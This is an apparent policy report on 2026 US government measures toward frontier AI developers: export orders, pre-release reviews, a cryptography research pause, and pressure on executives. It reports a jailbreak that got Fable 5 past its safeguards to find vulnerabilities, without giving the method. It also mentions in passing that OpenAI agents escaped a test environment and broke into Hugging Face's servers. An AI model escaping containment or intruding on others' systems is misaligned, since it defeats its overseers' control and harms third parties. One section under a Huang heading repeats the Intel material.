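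Rozenshtein suggests another argument for the government, that some of the model's answers are themselves controlled technology because they contain information needed for a cyberattack. That would fit the official worry better. But Lutnick's letter imposed the licence requirement on the models, and did not identify any dangerous category of answers. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser quoted by Gizmodo, thought the letter "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". (An API is the channel through which other software uses a model.)

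Rozenshtein still considered the legal framework plausible on its face, and sounder than the one behind the supply-chain designation. Commerce's claim is strongest for the weights, which are technology in the ordinary sense. However, a control on the weights alone would have affected Anthropic's foreign staff but not ordinary users, so it would have done little about the misuse that officials feared.

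Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic that was building Fable 5 into its legal software, sued the US government in Washington on June 23. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, the company employs developers who work from Canada, and it argued that no existing export classification covers access to a model hosted in the cloud. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion also claimed Commerce had exceeded its authority under the 2018 act.

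Legion dropped the case once access returned. Its lawyer Diana Shutzer, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, said the issue was whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The lawsuit ended before a court answered that question, so Commerce can rely on the same legal theory again.

### How serious the safeguard bypass was

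Both sides agree that Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had no obvious motive to exaggerate. In one case the model also wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic disclosed this on June 30, but its June 12 statement had mentioned only minor vulnerabilities that were already known.

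Rozenshtein summarizes the government's version, as given by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said the bypass could make a cyber weapon work, and that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Anthropic refused, and officials turned to export controls as a last resort. He accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

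Anthropic replied that the bypass revealed nothing unique to its new models. It reported that several other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, even the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If that is right, the shutdown gave little protection against this danger, since those other models remained in use. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but it also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

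Anthropic thought the finding minor because of how its safeguards work. Its classifiers block clearly dangerous requests and, as a safety margin, many that are probably harmless. A narrow bypass may unlock only requests within that margin, while a universal one would unlock a whole class of harmful abilities. Anthropic says that nobody had found a universal bypass of Fable 5, and that the Amazon technique gave access only to routine defensive work.

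Officials could reasonably worry about more than the one report. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. The safeguards were the main barrier between the public and those abilities, and a small bypass might have led to a larger one. Anthropic had conceded that someone would probably find a universal bypass eventually. The export lawyer Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, puts the case for stopping the possible export first and settling the technical dispute afterwards.

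Anthropic objected to the standard this would set. It argued that no developer can rule out a narrow bypass, so recalling models on those grounds would halt nearly every new release. The company did not dispute that the government should be able to stop an unsafe model, but it wanted a process set by statute, with clear rules and technical evidence.

The government's reasoning supports a brief suspension while experts check the finding, but it is a less convincing defence of the order Lutnick issued. A rule about nationality would not have stopped an American criminal from using the bypass. The administration also reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that Commerce acted before the classified tests under the new executive order could have begun, even though the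 executive order gave Commerce only a consultative role in designing those tests.

Some observers suspected that the order continued the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, and Hegseth's celebration of it encouraged the suspicion. But nobody has produced evidence of a retaliatory motive at Commerce comparable to the Pentagon memorandum that persuaded Judge Lin. The department was also willing to settle within three weeks, which is some evidence that it did not plan to ruin the company.

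The two sides had no agreed measure of how bad a bypass must be before a government should act. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use and how easily others could find it. The Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are accurate. The new classifier now blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also interrupts harmless coding work more often.

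### The request to pause cryptography research

An export order restricts a finished model, while a limit on research can stop a discovery from being made or keep it within a small group. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic was publishing its work on breaking codes, including a post about attacks its researchers had found using a Mythos model. One attack was on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and the other was on a weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither threatened systems in use.

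Later discoveries came closer to breaking the encryption that people rely on. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the federal testing centre about unexpectedly fast progress in the relevant mathematics. The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration then asked them to pause.

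The New York Times reported the request to OpenAI and Anthropic on December 3. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), a summary of that report, adds that the NSA wanted any further work confined to a small team in close contact with the agency. A Reuters story carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cites two unnamed sources who said that all three companies had complied. One of them said Anthropic paused in October, and both said Google's research nearly stopped in November. VandeHei wrote on December 6 that it was unclear whether every company had stopped.

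In their joint statement of December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI reported that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had told the government promptly and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They announced no pause, but they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

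The statement is compatible with a pause, which the companies neither confirmed nor denied. But they also defended such research, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate work will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That defence would be odd if they were content to stop. Yet OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast broadcast the next day that the government was right to decide how such sensitive work proceeds and "who sees what when".

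The NSA may want more than a pause. According to Geo News, it has shown the companies proposed rules that would require people in the AI industry to have a government security clearance for sensitive cryptography work and would let the agency see any important code-breaking result first. The rules would also limit what commercial customers can do with AI in cryptography. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would be legally binding or who would enforce them. A clearance requirement would be the strictest US limit on cryptography since the government tried and failed to control encryption in the 1990s.

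There is a good safety argument for delay. Nobody can recall a method of attack once it has leaked, and organizations need years to replace their encryption. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which are hurrying, expect to need until the first half of 2027 to move their own systems to newer standards unaffected by the weaknesses. Intelligence officials fear that China could steal unfinished work from the companies in the meantime, and a pause leaves less to steal. Apart from defence, seeing new attacks first would also help the NSA break foreign codes. But the agency did not simply keep these discoveries to itself, and on December 2 it publicly urged a faster move to the new standards.

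Critics reply that the United States cannot stop research elsewhere. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," the security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters. Another Reuters source said Anthropic had already lost nearly two months to the pause, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. A halt also prevents defenders from learning which systems they most urgently need to replace.

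The case for a pause depends largely on whether a foreign laboratory would make the same discoveries before organizations have switched to new encryption. Two American companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that such discoveries do not need one exceptional team. But both had models near the front of the field, and the statement does not establish that they found the same flaws. A pause of a few months while the most important systems switch is easier to defend than an open-ended one.

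### The four questions applied

| Question | Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Request to pause cryptography research |
|---|---|---|
| Is it binding? | Yes, as a licence requirement | Not on its face |
| Does it name one company? | Yes, Anthropic | No, it reportedly reached three |
| Can a court or a lapsed contract undo it? | A court might have, but Commerce lifted it first | There is no published order to challenge |
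| Does it transfer a decision right? | Yes, over customers, for 18 days | Yes, over research, if the companies complied |

The June order was the most forceful measure the government had yet used on a frontier model, but it didn't last long enough to count as subordination. The government still helps choose who may use Mythos 5 even though the order has ended, which is a stronger sign of subordination. That evidence is also mixed, because Anthropic has its own reasons to keep the model from most customers and had long wanted to cooperate more closely with officials on testing.

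A company that refused the NSA's cryptography request would be taking a risk, even if nobody threatened it. The request looks weaker because it carries no stated penalty, but all three developers had seen Commerce shut down Anthropic's best models overnight, and the NSA decides which models fall under the government's pre-release review.

Whether the request subordinates a company also depends on what the company wants. Altman's remarks suggest that OpenAI accepts the government's authority over code-breaking, in which case the pause is closer to cooperation. Anthropic's position is less clear. If it wants to resume and the NSA keeps refusing, it will have lost a right to decide what it researches, which it exercised freely earlier in the year.

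### Signs of escalation and retreat

A second is-informed letter would be the clearest sign that export controls were escalating, especially if Commerce again claimed power over remote access. A letter to OpenAI or Google would weaken the suspicion that officials were singling out Anthropic, but it would also show that they saw the June order as a tool to use on developers generally. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported that developers and their customers already feared further intervention.

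The government's explanation for an order is also worth watching. In an August 3 letter to the administration, five senators asked for its standards, its legal authority and the names of the officials who make the decisions (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). They also wanted companies to have notice, a chance to present technical evidence, deadlines for decisions and a way to appeal. A new order without these protections would be a worse sign than the first, because the administration could no longer say it had been caught unprepared.

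If Congress passed the Remote Access Security Act, Commerce would have firmer authority over foreign access to controlled technology, and a company would find an order harder to challenge. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a control with technical thresholds that apply to all developers. That would move away from secret, case-by-case orders, though it might cover more models.

In cryptography, the government would be escalating if it turned the NSA's proposals into requirements, particularly the proposal that the agency see results first, which would permanently give it access to discoveries before publication. An end date for the pause would suggest de-escalation, as would a decision by the companies to publish their methods once the vulnerable systems have changed over.

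The administration has a commercial reason to hold back from such orders. The senators noted that the share price of one Chinese AI developer under US export restrictions roughly doubled after the June order. Other news may have contributed, but foreign customers had just learned that Washington could remove an American model within hours. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban would shake confidence in the whole American industry.

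Outsiders may miss the next order. Commerce does not publish is-informed letters, and the June one became known because Anthropic announced it and Bloomberg obtained the text. If a company complied without announcing it, the only signs might be indirect, such as new nationality checks or a model that becomes unavailable to foreign users without explanation. A halt in research is even harder to detect, because companies have their own good reasons to withhold a dangerous method. A missing paper is therefore weak evidence of a halt unless former staff, officials or the company explain why it never appeared.

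## Conditions on the release of new models

The export order of June 2026 took two models away from customers who already had them. The administration also reviews models before their release. Officials call this review voluntary, but OpenAI held back a model at the government's request in June, and officials have reportedly begun choosing the first customers for new models. A voluntary review can become a licence in practice, even if no law requires one, because a developer that depends on the government's goodwill may not dare to launch without its approval.

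Government testing does not by itself limit a release. Under agreements from the Biden years, NIST received major models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after launch. In May 2026, several large technology companies agreed to share models with the government. According to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, officials were not blocking releases at that point, but their reviews could influence how and when models reached the public.

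### What the June order provides

Under the review set out in Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, as printed in the Federal Register, a developer asks the government whether a model still under development counts as a covered frontier model. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, and the partners receive the model early so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

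The test for whether a model is covered is classified, and agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". A company that does not know the threshold has to ask officials whether its model is covered, which brings them into its launch plans. A commentator quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* called the secrecy "egregious" and pointed out that most of the developers' employees have no security clearance.

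Under the order, the 30-day limit ends when the model goes to trusted partners, and there is no limit on how long it may then stay with them. Officials could therefore keep to the 30 days and still ask a developer to put off its public launch for months. Some summaries, including EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, instead describe the 30 days as a limit on review before public release.

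Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so an agency cannot cite section 3 as its authority to block a release. But section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export law against Anthropic. The Center for American Progress calls the administration's actions a stark contradiction of the disclaimer. They contradict its spirit but are legally compatible with it, because the disclaimer never covered export controls and so gave developers no protection from them.

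### The draft Trump rejected

The version of the executive order that Trump refused to sign on May 21 would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", PBS reported. Mandatory review had support inside the administration that spring. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, had suggested vetting new models before release "just like an FDA drug".

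Accounts differ on how much changed. BGR found two notable differences, the shorter window and a consultative role for the commerce secretary. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) reports that the disclaimer in section 3(c) was also new. If it was, opponents of licensing won a point of principle as well as a window 60 days shorter. Otherwise, they won little besides the shorter window. The cut made the review less burdensome for developers, but officials can still influence which models are covered and who receives them first.

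### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The administration tried this arrangement on OpenAI before its framework existed. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when the White House Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy asked it to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who had signed the export order against Anthropic twelve days earlier, discussed the model with Sam Altman on June 24. According to an Axios source, Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

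About 20 companies received GPT-5.6 on June 26. OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the arrangement more mildly, saying that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government". Requiring approval for each customer would give officials a veto over OpenAI's choices, which sharing a list would not. The public evidence does not settle which account is more accurate. The evidence that the government changed the release date is clearer. Altman wrote on social media that the preview replaced "the open access launch we were planning on".

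Officials had a reasonable security case for intervening. A source told Axios that they did so because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities, and OpenAI's results partly support that description. On ExploitBench, a test of skill at exploiting software flaws, GPT-5.6 Sol performed about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview while producing roughly a third as much output. When OpenAI tested it against the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI concluded that the model was below the "critical" level in its safety framework. It also conceded that benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model, and gave that as a reason for a phased release.

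The company therefore had its own reasons for caution, but it objected to the government's method. It did not want this kind of access process to become "the long-term default", and said it was cooperating because that was the surest way to launch more widely within weeks.

On July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had given the "green light". Late that day, OpenAI announced that it would launch publicly on July 9, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The timing suggests that OpenAI had been waiting for the decision. A White House official disputed that anyone had "cleared" the model and said that no law requires such permission. The official is right about the law, but that does not explain why OpenAI postponed a launch it wanted.

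The public launch came 13 days after the preview, close to the couple of weeks Altman had told his staff to expect. A government determined to keep control of the model would probably have delayed the launch longer. But the short delay also made it easy for OpenAI to agree, so the episode is weak evidence of what would happen if officials asked for six months.

### Who chooses the first users

On July 14 the White House launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that Trump's order had called for. Three days later CNBC reported that the administration was choosing who gets early access to new models. According to a summary in Quartz (2026), one CNBC source said Gold Eagle would become a central body with authority to decide which partners receive them.

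Trump's order does not give the clearinghouse this role. Under section 2, the clearinghouse coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. Section 3 covers the selection of partners and makes it a joint decision with the developer. The White House's announcement of Gold Eagle also covered only vulnerabilities. Either CNBC's source misunderstood the programme, or the administration gave the clearinghouse a second, more powerful role.

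The legal basis is unclear in either case. Gold Eagle appears to depend on a 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats, and a senior official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if Congress let those protections lapse. But the law does not authorize anyone to choose a developer's customers.

Officials may know better than a developer which power grids, banks and hospitals most need time to repair their systems before attackers get a similar model, which is a good reason to involve them in choosing who gets early access. But early access is also valuable to companies and organizations that have no such need, so the choice is open to abuse. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives a model to one political party before an election and withholds it from the other, or that delays a company's release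 while approving a rival's. It offers no evidence that either has happened, but argues that outsiders could not find out, because the government has published neither the names of the trusted partners nor the criteria for choosing them.

### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the framework for the review, and the next day it met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Fortune (2026) reported that those present agreed to the arrangement but that the administration did not plan to publish it. An official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

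*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the White House's review would not cover lower-cost models that anyone can download. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the White House largely left open-source developers out of its preview of the rules. The exemption spares these developers the review for now, but a small company whose next model might cross the threshold cannot plan for rules that only its larger competitors have read. Groups from both the left and the right have asked the White House to publish the framework.

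Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the documents from four agencies on August 7 and sued on September 1. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) asks for the framework's text, its legal basis, the names of participants and the criteria for granting access, but not the classified tests or thresholds. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the National Cyber Director's office later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On October 13 Conner still listed basic matters as unknown, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

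There are plausible reasons to keep the test questions secret. Siméon Campos, the founder of an AI startup, warned in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that developers might "game" the benchmarks to escape regulation. A published test of hacking ability might also help attackers. Neither risk explains why the public cannot know how long officials have to decide, which companies take part or what a rejected company can do.

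The secrecy is only weak evidence about the framework's contents, since officials also withhold harmless documents out of habit or to avoid criticism. But it does prevent a company left off the list of partners from telling whether the government treated it unfairly. It also affects safety researchers. In July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI and outside evaluators published detailed accounts within about six weeks. Protect Democracy points out that nobody outside can tell whether the government's review tests for such behaviour.

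Two other developments have made the review harder to check. CAISSI, the federal testing centre, no longer publishes its research, so outsiders have lost a civilian source of technical findings to compare with official decisions. In September, the White House reportedly wanted US officials to examine new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's AI Security Institute could.

The request about Britain may be innocent, since a government can reasonably want to know what an American model can do before a foreign agency receives it, even an ally's. If British testers still get the model early enough to finish their work before launch, the request changes only the order of testing. But if they get it too late, or need the US government's permission, the developer can no longer freely seek a second opinion, and the public loses a check on the American assessment.

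### How a request gains the force of a licence

The White House has no general power to punish a company for releasing an AI model without approval, as a licensing authority could. But it has other ways to retaliate, and a developer that ignores officials over a launch may lose or be denied a contract, an export licence or a permit.

Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* describes this form of pressure in an earlier intervention over Mythos. The White House had no specific authority to block the model and no stated threshold for doing so. Anthropic could in theory have refused the request, but that would have worsened relations that were already poor. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

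The shutdown of Fable 5 made it much clearer what a company risks by defying the government. OpenAI gave up only 13 days of public sales by agreeing to the request about GPT-5.6, and it knew a wider launch was likely to follow. A company that compares the two outcomes will probably comply even if officials never threaten it.

Officials can also obtain commitments in return for approval, as they may have done with Anthropic in June and as US agencies have done with telephone companies that need licences. But a developer with informal approval lacks a licence holder's usual right to demand reasons and a hearing if the government tries to withdraw permission. OpenAI had no such protection for GPT-5.6, and Commerce could have restricted the model a week after its launch.

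### Disagreement over what the review is

People with quite different politics regard the review as a licensing system. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on June 26 by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours technological progress, argued that the order had really set up an involuntary system of preapproval. The left-leaning Center for American Progress reached the same conclusion, so the criticism is hard to dismiss as partisan. The Center accepts that the government may sometimes have to restrict a dangerous model, and even that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but it opposes a president exercising that power alone and in secret.

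The administration maintains that developers take part by choice and that it steps in only when a model's abilities require it. OpenAI gave this some support by describing its own case as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's, according to Fortune (2026). But a company hoping for quick approval has good reason to speak politely about the officials who grant it, so OpenAI's conduct is better evidence than its description. The company accepted an unwanted delay on terms it had not expected.

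Some supporters of AI safety rules have the opposite complaint, that the review is too weak. The Just Security essay argues that a voluntary system cannot bind a developer that does not want to be bound, such as a reckless company, one controlled by a foreign adversary or one that changes its mind. It adds that the government is well placed to do more, because hacking ability is unusually easy to test. Testers can check whether a software flaw exists and whether a model can exploit it. Researchers disagree much more about how to measure whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon.

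The review can be too strong for some developers and too weak for others. Informal pressure works best on companies that want government contracts, foreign customers and good relations with regulators, and these companies already test their models and talk to officials. It works worst on developers with little to lose from displeasing the government. The exemption for open models is a further weakness, because a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. The exemption may be sensible while open models are well below the danger threshold, but it would become hard to defend once one of them crossed it.

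Developers mainly want to know the rules in advance. OpenAI said it was working with the administration on a "repeatable process for future model releases", and after its models went offline, Anthropic asked for a process set by statute. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both companies, told Axios that he supports clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". A statute would also benefit large developers commercially if its requirements were expensive for smaller rivals to meet, so large developers' support for one does not prove that it would be fair.

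### Proposals for a law

Congress has discussed a legal basis for the review but has not provided one. It could keep the voluntary approach or require testing before release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (July 9, 2026). The voluntary approach leaves gaps if a major developer declines to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if officials have too little time to find the dangers. The review also stores sensitive details about models in government systems, which could attract spies and criminals.

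The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment, and a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act covers security testing and transparency. Members of Congress introduced the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act later in the summer. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that lawmakers attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy in August. But in October the review was still based on an executive order, and Senators Cantwell and Rounds were still asking the administration to make testing mandatory.

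The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president temporarily restrict a model, provided that the government discloses the restriction and courts can review it. Congress might also be able to overrule the president. Such a law would better protect developers from arbitrary decisions, but it would also make government control last longer, because an informal practice might fade under the next president while a statute would remain until Congress voted to change it.

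### Tests that separate testing from control

A government can learn what a model does without deciding when the developer may sell it. The following tests help show whether a government is doing only the first or both.

| Test | What to expect if officials only test | Public evidence in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Anyone can read the procedure, even if the test questions stay secret | The White House has withheld the framework |
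| Binding deadlines | The developer may launch when the government's time runs out | The order limits access before partner release to 30 days, but not the partner stage |
| Appeal | A developer can challenge a finding before someone other than the reviewer | The order creates no enforceable rights, and no appeal process is public |
| Equal treatment | Similar models wait for similar periods | Officials intervened with both OpenAI and Anthropic, but much more harshly with Anthropic |
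| Freedom to decline | A developer refuses and suffers no penalty elsewhere | No refusal of the review is publicly known |

A deadline for the government's decision is a more revealing test than published criteria or an appeal process. Officials could publish fair criteria and still pressure developers privately, and a missing appeal process matters little if the government never delays a release. Officials can stop a model by doing nothing if the developer must keep waiting after the deadline, but if the developer can then launch without an answer, the government has to justify any further delay.

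It is hard to judge from two cases whether the government treats developers equally. Officials asked OpenAI to wait before its launch, while Anthropic's models were already on sale when the concern arose, so some difference in treatment was to be expected. A fairer comparison would need several models of similar ability and the dates when each developer first showed its model to officials, released it to partners and released it to the public. Developers often announce both release dates, and it would be a warning sign if the gap between them were much longer for one company without explanation.

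The most direct test of whether pre-release review is voluntary is whether developers are free to decline it, and no case has clearly tested this so far. The closest is Fable 5. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) reported that Commerce acted after Anthropic and officials disagreed about whether the model was safe. But that dispute was about a safeguard on a released model, and Anthropic had not refused a pre-release review. To settle the question, a developer would have to launch a covered model over an official objection. If its contracts, export rights and access to officials then stayed the same, the government's description of the review as voluntary would be much more credible.

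## Pressure on executives, researchers and staff

To launch a model over a government's objection, a developer would need an executive willing to give the order and researchers able to carry it out. Governments can pressure both, and in recent disputes their methods have ranged from insults on social media to bans on leaving the country.

Staff are a point of leverage because they know things that are not written down. A government that seized a developer's computers would have the weights of its current models and could run them. But it could not learn from the weights why engineers chose one mix of training data over another, which experiments failed or how to rescue a training run that goes wrong, and the people who know can resign. OpenAI's board faced this problem in November 2023, when it used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to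 leave, and Altman was back within five days.

Executives approve contracts, usage policies and release dates, so a new chief executive can reverse a company's position without any change in ownership. Pressure can also work on executives who keep their jobs, because they may be risking their own reputation or freedom to travel for a policy that mainly benefits the company.

### Public attacks and demands to resign

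On February 26, 2026, the day Anthropic publicly refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon's negotiator Emil Michael wrote on social media that Dario Amodei was "a liar" with a "God-complex". Officials may respond to a company's public criticism, and an insult doesn't give the government any say in the company's decisions. It becomes a warning sign if the government then penalizes the company and cites what its leaders said. That happened within a week, when Michael counted Anthropic's hostility in the press against it in his risk memorandum.

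A government can go further and demand that a leader resign. On August 7, 2025, Trump wrote that Lip-Bu Tan, the chief executive of the chipmaker Intel, was "highly CONFLICTED and must resign, immediately". Tan had invested in many Chinese companies. He had also led Cadence Design Systems while it illegally sold chip-design tools to a Chinese military university. Cadence had agreed in July to plead guilty over those sales. Senator Tom Cotton had questioned Intel's board about both matters days before Trump's post. Intel was receiving federal money to make chips for the military, so the security concern was reasonable.

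Tan met Trump on August 11, and Trump praised him afterwards. On August 22 Intel announced that the government would take a stake in the company, and Tan kept his job. Trump connected the two events, saying of Tan, "He walked in wanting to keep his job", and boasting that Tan had ended up giving the country $10 billion. But Trump often exaggerates his skill as a negotiator, and Intel had its own reasons to want the money. Notes of the August 11 meeting would show whether Trump made the stake a condition of Tan keeping his job. Neither side announced that Tan had given up any Chinese investments, though a government worried mainly about a conflict of interest would have asked him to.

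### Jensen Huang's eleven days away from Nvidia

Public demands that an executive resign can precede a government's move to take a stake in the company. On August 7, 2025, President Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign immediately, calling him "highly conflicted" after a senator raised concerns about his ties to Chinese companies. Tan met Trump at the White House four days later and kept his job. On August 22, Intel announced that the US government would take a stake of about 10% in the company. Intel makes chips and is not a frontier AI developer, but a government could put similar pressure on a developer's executives.

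Nvidia announced on November 23 that its board had voted unanimously to reinstate him. The board said "input from senior levels of the United States government" had made it confident that his return posed no national security risk. A committee of independent directors is still investigating the matter. The board also created a committee on national security and export controls and began looking for a chief compliance officer.

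The innocent explanation is strong. Any board would worry about a chief executive whom a foreign intelligence service had targeted, and only the government knows what its counterintelligence officers have found. The public accounts attribute his resignation to the revelations and mention no official demand for it. But the board relied on the government's view when it chose its chief executive, and NPR reported that Trump claimed credit for his return.

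Which of these readings is correct depends on what the "input" was. If officials told the board what they knew and let it choose, they acted as security advisers. If they told it whom to appoint, or asked for something in return, such as a change in sales to China, they exercised decision-making power over the company's leadership. The new committee and compliance officer do not prove that there was a bargain, because they address the security concern directly.

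After his return, Huang apologized at a Senate hearing on December 3 for falling short of company standards and testified that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips, PBS reported. Newsweek reported that a Justice Department official had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, but that lawmakers planned to continue their investigation.

### Clearances and nationality

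Security clearances give the government leverage over individual employees. In April 2025 Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the federal cybersecurity agency who had rejected Trump's claims of fraud in the 2020 election. The same memorandum suspended the clearances of Krebs's colleagues at the security company SentinelOne, pending a review. Krebs resigned from SentinelOne a week later. He said the decision was his own and that he needed to fight from outside the company.

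A president can reasonably withdraw the clearance of a former official he distrusts, but his distrust does not explain the action against the official's colleagues. A specific finding about one of them would have been evidence of a security motive. SentinelOne lost little because fewer than ten of its employees held clearances.

Federal rules require the most senior manager of a company with a facility clearance to hold a personal clearance at the same level. By denying or revoking that personal clearance, the government could force a frontier developer with classified contracts to choose between its chief executive and its classified work. Courts have rarely reviewed the merits of clearance decisions since the Supreme Court's 1988 ruling in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, so the executive would have little chance of reversing one.

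Limits based on nationality can affect far more people. The June export order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom may have helped to build the models. This may have been an unintended effect of the deemed-export rule, and Lutnick's early exemption of these employees for Mythos 5 supports that reading. Intent would be more likely if a later order exempted customers but not researchers, or if Commerce granted licences to some researchers and refused them to others without giving reasons.

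The NSA reportedly proposed requiring a security clearance for sensitive cryptography work, a restriction that would last longer. Only US citizens normally qualify for a clearance, so the rule would exclude most foreign researchers, even those their employer trusted.

### Compelled testimony and interrupted share sales

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection law, and its chairman also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force. On October 14, ten days after Trump announced the force, the FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Axios report *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said each subpoena was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The source also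 said the agency planned to make top executives testify.

On October 26, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, the same day Anthropic was pitching its initial public offering, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). The agency said people at other AI companies had received such demands too.

A demand for testimony puts more pressure on an individual than a request for documents does. Executives must answer under oath, a false answer can be a crime, and the government may use the transcript in a later lawsuit. But a company can ask the FTC to narrow or cancel a demand, and the agency needs a court order to enforce one.

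There are good reasons to see the investigation as ordinary enforcement. It began in the summer, before Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, and it covers OpenAI as well as Anthropic. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers in July. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* connects the subpoenas with growing public concern about frontier models. The press reported the agency's plan to question executives eleven days before the testimony demand, which makes the demand's timing less suspicious.

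The FTC's questions would be better evidence than the date. Questions about incidents and misleading safety promises fit the agency's job, but questions about Anthropic's refusal of Pentagon terms would not. Officials' past remarks can also be evidence. In August 2025 federal judge Sparkle Sooknanan temporarily blocked an FTC demand for documents from the watchdog group Media Matters because she found it was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. She relied partly on hostile comments by the agency's chairman and senior staff.

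The investigation's outcome will also be informative. FTC cases often end in a consent order, a settlement that typically binds a company for 20 years. An order requiring approval for each new model would take a decision right from Anthropic, while one requiring only accurate descriptions of its safeguards would not. Curi reports that Anthropic has warned the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design.

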